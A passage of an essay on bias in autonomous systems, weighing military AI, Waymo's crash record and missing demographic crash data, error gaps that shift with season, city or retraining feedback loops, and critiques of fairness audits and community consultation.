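Soldiers are biased too, so a machine with lower and more equal error rates might be an improvement. Bruun and Bo accept that bias in war is old, but they think the speed and scale of these systems leave people less time to catch a mistake. *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (Acheson, 2025) argues that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. Whether a particular weapon would do better than soldiers is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends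 on the setting. A machine may well recognise a tank better than a tired soldier does, but deciding whether a man with a rifle is a hunter depends on local knowledge.

Bruun and Bo would restrict autonomous weapons to situations where the risk of harmful bias is low, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in places without civilians. They also note that making a dataset more representative of a local population requires collecting more information about that population, which may mean more surveillance. Blanchard and Bruun, also of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, add that bias can come from how people use a system as well as from society and from the system's development. An accuracy test before deployment cannot measure the bias that comes from use.

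In March 2024 nine states, including Germany, Canada and Mexico, submitted a working paper on bias in autonomous weapons to the international talks on these weapons, according to SIPRI (2024). But Bruun and Bo found that states had rarely discussed in detail how bias leads to harm or what to do about it.

### Safer for everyone, but not equally

Consider two self-driving cars and the human drivers they would replace. The figures are invented injuries per million crossings:

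| | Adults | Children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Car A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Car B | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Car B has no gap in risk between adults and children, but car A is safer for both. Choosing B for the sake of equality would be levelling down, and it would injure one more child and three more adults per million crossings. Car A increases inequality by one measure, the ratio of children's risk to adults' risk, which is 3 with car A and 1.6 with human drivers.

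An egalitarian can fairly answer that A and B are not the only options. Car A cuts adults' risk by 80% and children's by about 63%, which suggests that its maker could protect children better. It makes sense to ask the maker to do so, but the gap is a poor reason to keep car A off the road while human drivers injure more adults and more children.

The best real example is Waymo's crash record. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 that Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They had 9 that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less common than expected, although the cars have not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

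*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent IIHS study, examined Waymo's record up to the end of 2024. The researchers read each crash report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers. That supports the overall finding, but the study covered only 50 million miles and included a single crash with a pedestrian. The rate of pedestrian crashes could plausibly have been anywhere from 97% lower than for human drivers to 69% higher. The evidence for a large improvement for pedestrians therefore comes from Waymo's own, longer record.

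Waymo splits its figures by city, severity and type of crash, but not by age, sex, race or disability. The totals still limit how unequal the benefit can be. The seven crashes recorded are about 7.5% of the 93 expected, so even if all seven had injured members of one group, that group would have had fewer crashes than expected if it accounted for more than 7.5% of the expected total. Chance affects so small a count, and the underlying figure could be as high as 14, which would raise the threshold to about 15%. Women almost certainly account for more than that share of expected crashes, and older people may.

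Wheelchair users probably account for a small share of pedestrian crashes, so their risk could rise even when the total falls sharply. The published totals show seven injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the roughly 100 expected. If wheelchair users accounted for 2% of the expected crashes, or about two, and all seven injured pedestrians were wheelchair users, their risk would have more than tripled. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published totals cannot rule it out.

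The federal reports do not supply the missing data. The form described in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, which companies used until June 2025, has 137 fields. They include the weather, the speed limit and which corner of the car was damaged, but not the age, sex, race or disability of anyone hurt. The form identifies a person on foot only as a "pedestrian". NHTSA has since shortened the form by dropping items that are not safety critical, according to a May 2026 notice in the Federal Register.

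Details of individual crashes sometimes become public, but isolated cases are not enough to calculate a rate. Teoh and colleagues mention a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries, and US crash investigators took up the case. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate even an overall crash rate for them, let alone one for children.

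According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), IIHS wants the regulator to use the injury scales found in other federal crash databases and to make every company disclose its mileage, and Waymo supports more robust reporting. A field for the injured person's approximate age would be a small addition. Adding race and disability would be harder because there are so few crashes that a public entry for a wheelchair user in Phoenix in a given month could identify someone. National totals released once a year would reduce that risk.

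### Results that go out of date

A gap in error rates between groups can appear without any change to the software. Suppose a robot misses 20% of people in dark clothes and 5% of everyone else. In summer, 30% of older people and 30% of younger people wear dark clothes, so the robot misses 9.5% of each group. In winter, 80% of older people and 50% of younger people wear them. The robot then misses 17% of older people and 12.5% of younger people, a gap of 4.5 points that a summer test would not have shown.

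Moving to a new city can have the same effect. The cities in Waymo's record get almost no snow, so its figures come from streets where few people wear heavy winter clothes. Results vary even among those cities. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's vehicles had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, though the Austin figure comes from only two crashes. They warn that their findings may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has not yet operated.

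Crash records accumulate too slowly to catch a bad software update. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each to compare. Its cars have had about one crash that injured a pedestrian per 39 million miles. If a new release doubled that rate, there would be about five such crashes in the next 100 million miles instead of two or three, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting the same doubling for a group that makes up a tenth of pedestrians would take billions of miles.

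Waymo says it tests every release against acceptance criteria before using it, and that is the right stage to check for a new gap. Outsiders have trouble checking each release because, although the federal form asks for the software version, a company can claim that the answer is confidential, and the public file then shows it as redacted.

The most awkward changes come from the machine's own behaviour. Suppose a predictor misses 20% of the wheelchair users and 5% of the walking adults who want to cross, the car gives way only to people it expects to cross, and nobody crosses unless the car gives way. The developer trains each new version on the log of the one before. People who wanted to cross but were left waiting appear in that log as people who stayed put, so the next version learns not to expect them. If each version still misses 20% and 5% of the people who crossed in its training log,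 the results for 1,000 people in each group are:

| Version | Measured miss rates | Wheelchair users given way to | Walking adults given way to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% and 5% | 800 | 950 |
| 2 | 20% and 5% | 640 | 903 |
| 3 | 20% and 5% | 512 | 857 |
| 4 | 20% and 5% | 410 | 815 |

The measured gap stays at 15 points through all four versions, while the real gap grows from 15 points to about 40. In practice, the feedback would be weaker, because some people cross anyway and human drivers also stop for them. Developers can break the loop by having people label who seemed to want to cross, or by keeping a fixed set of test scenes that no earlier version influenced. More frequent monitoring would not help if it relied on the same logs.

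### Alarms and certificates

Despite these limits, some people still use fairness metrics as warnings. They treat a gap between groups as a reason to investigate, but don't consider the absence of one strong evidence of fairness. Past findings support this use. Comparing miss rates showed that research detectors find children less reliably than adults, and comparing patients' health at equal scores exposed bias in the health-care program. Without such measurements, people would have little basis for disputing a company's claim that its robot is fair.

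Critics worry about what happens when a system passes an audit. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) call the danger "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an audit then makes the result seem legitimate, even if no one intends to deceive. They cite a 2019 paper by Selbst and colleagues on this kind of abstraction, in which designers treat a model as separate from the institution that uses it. Jacobs and Wallach similarly warn that people may adopt a system labelled "fair" without examining it, because they assume the label guarantees fairness.

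The maker of a shopping centre's security robot could show that it wrongly stops 2% of visitors in every ethnic group, and the owner could advertise that result. But the audit would not have covered whether a robot should be stopping shoppers at all. Some tasks, such as picking out criminals by their faces, should be refused however equal the errors are.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about failed tests and the other about passed ones. The critics' case is weaker as a claim about what audits usually do. In Ragnedda and Ruiu's main example, the health-care program, outside researchers used measurement to expose a bad target, which doesn't show an audit helping a bad system survive. New York's hiring audits come closer to showing that, since some employers paid for an audit and published it only if they liked the result. The critics do establish that an audit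 should state who chose the target and what the alternatives were.

### Who chooses the goals and limits

Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to cover who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. They also want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before deployment, not just report harm afterwards. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, but only encourages them to involve affected groups "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu would add their questions to these assessments and to public purchasing, which would not require a new regulator.

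A city issuing permits for delivery robots could have wheelchair users and blind pedestrians help decide how long a robot may block a dropped kerb, what miss rate would end the trial, and whether robots belong on the narrowest pavements at all. These decisions don't require statistical training, though someone would have to explain how many test encounters each limit would need.

The people who take part in a consultation may not be typical, and they may disagree. For example, blind pedestrians might want robots to make a noise that residents want silenced. Children can hardly take part, and many of the people a robotaxi passes are only visiting the city. A company could hold a consultation, change nothing and then advertise that it had consulted, which would mislead people in the same way as a badly chosen fairness score.

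It is harder to reduce a consultation to a formality when the people consulted have binding power over something specific, such as the miss rate at which a permit lapses. This does not mean a majority should decide everything. Wheelchair users would lose most votes on how much risk they should bear for other people's deliveries, so a city would also need a minimum level of protection that no vote could lower.
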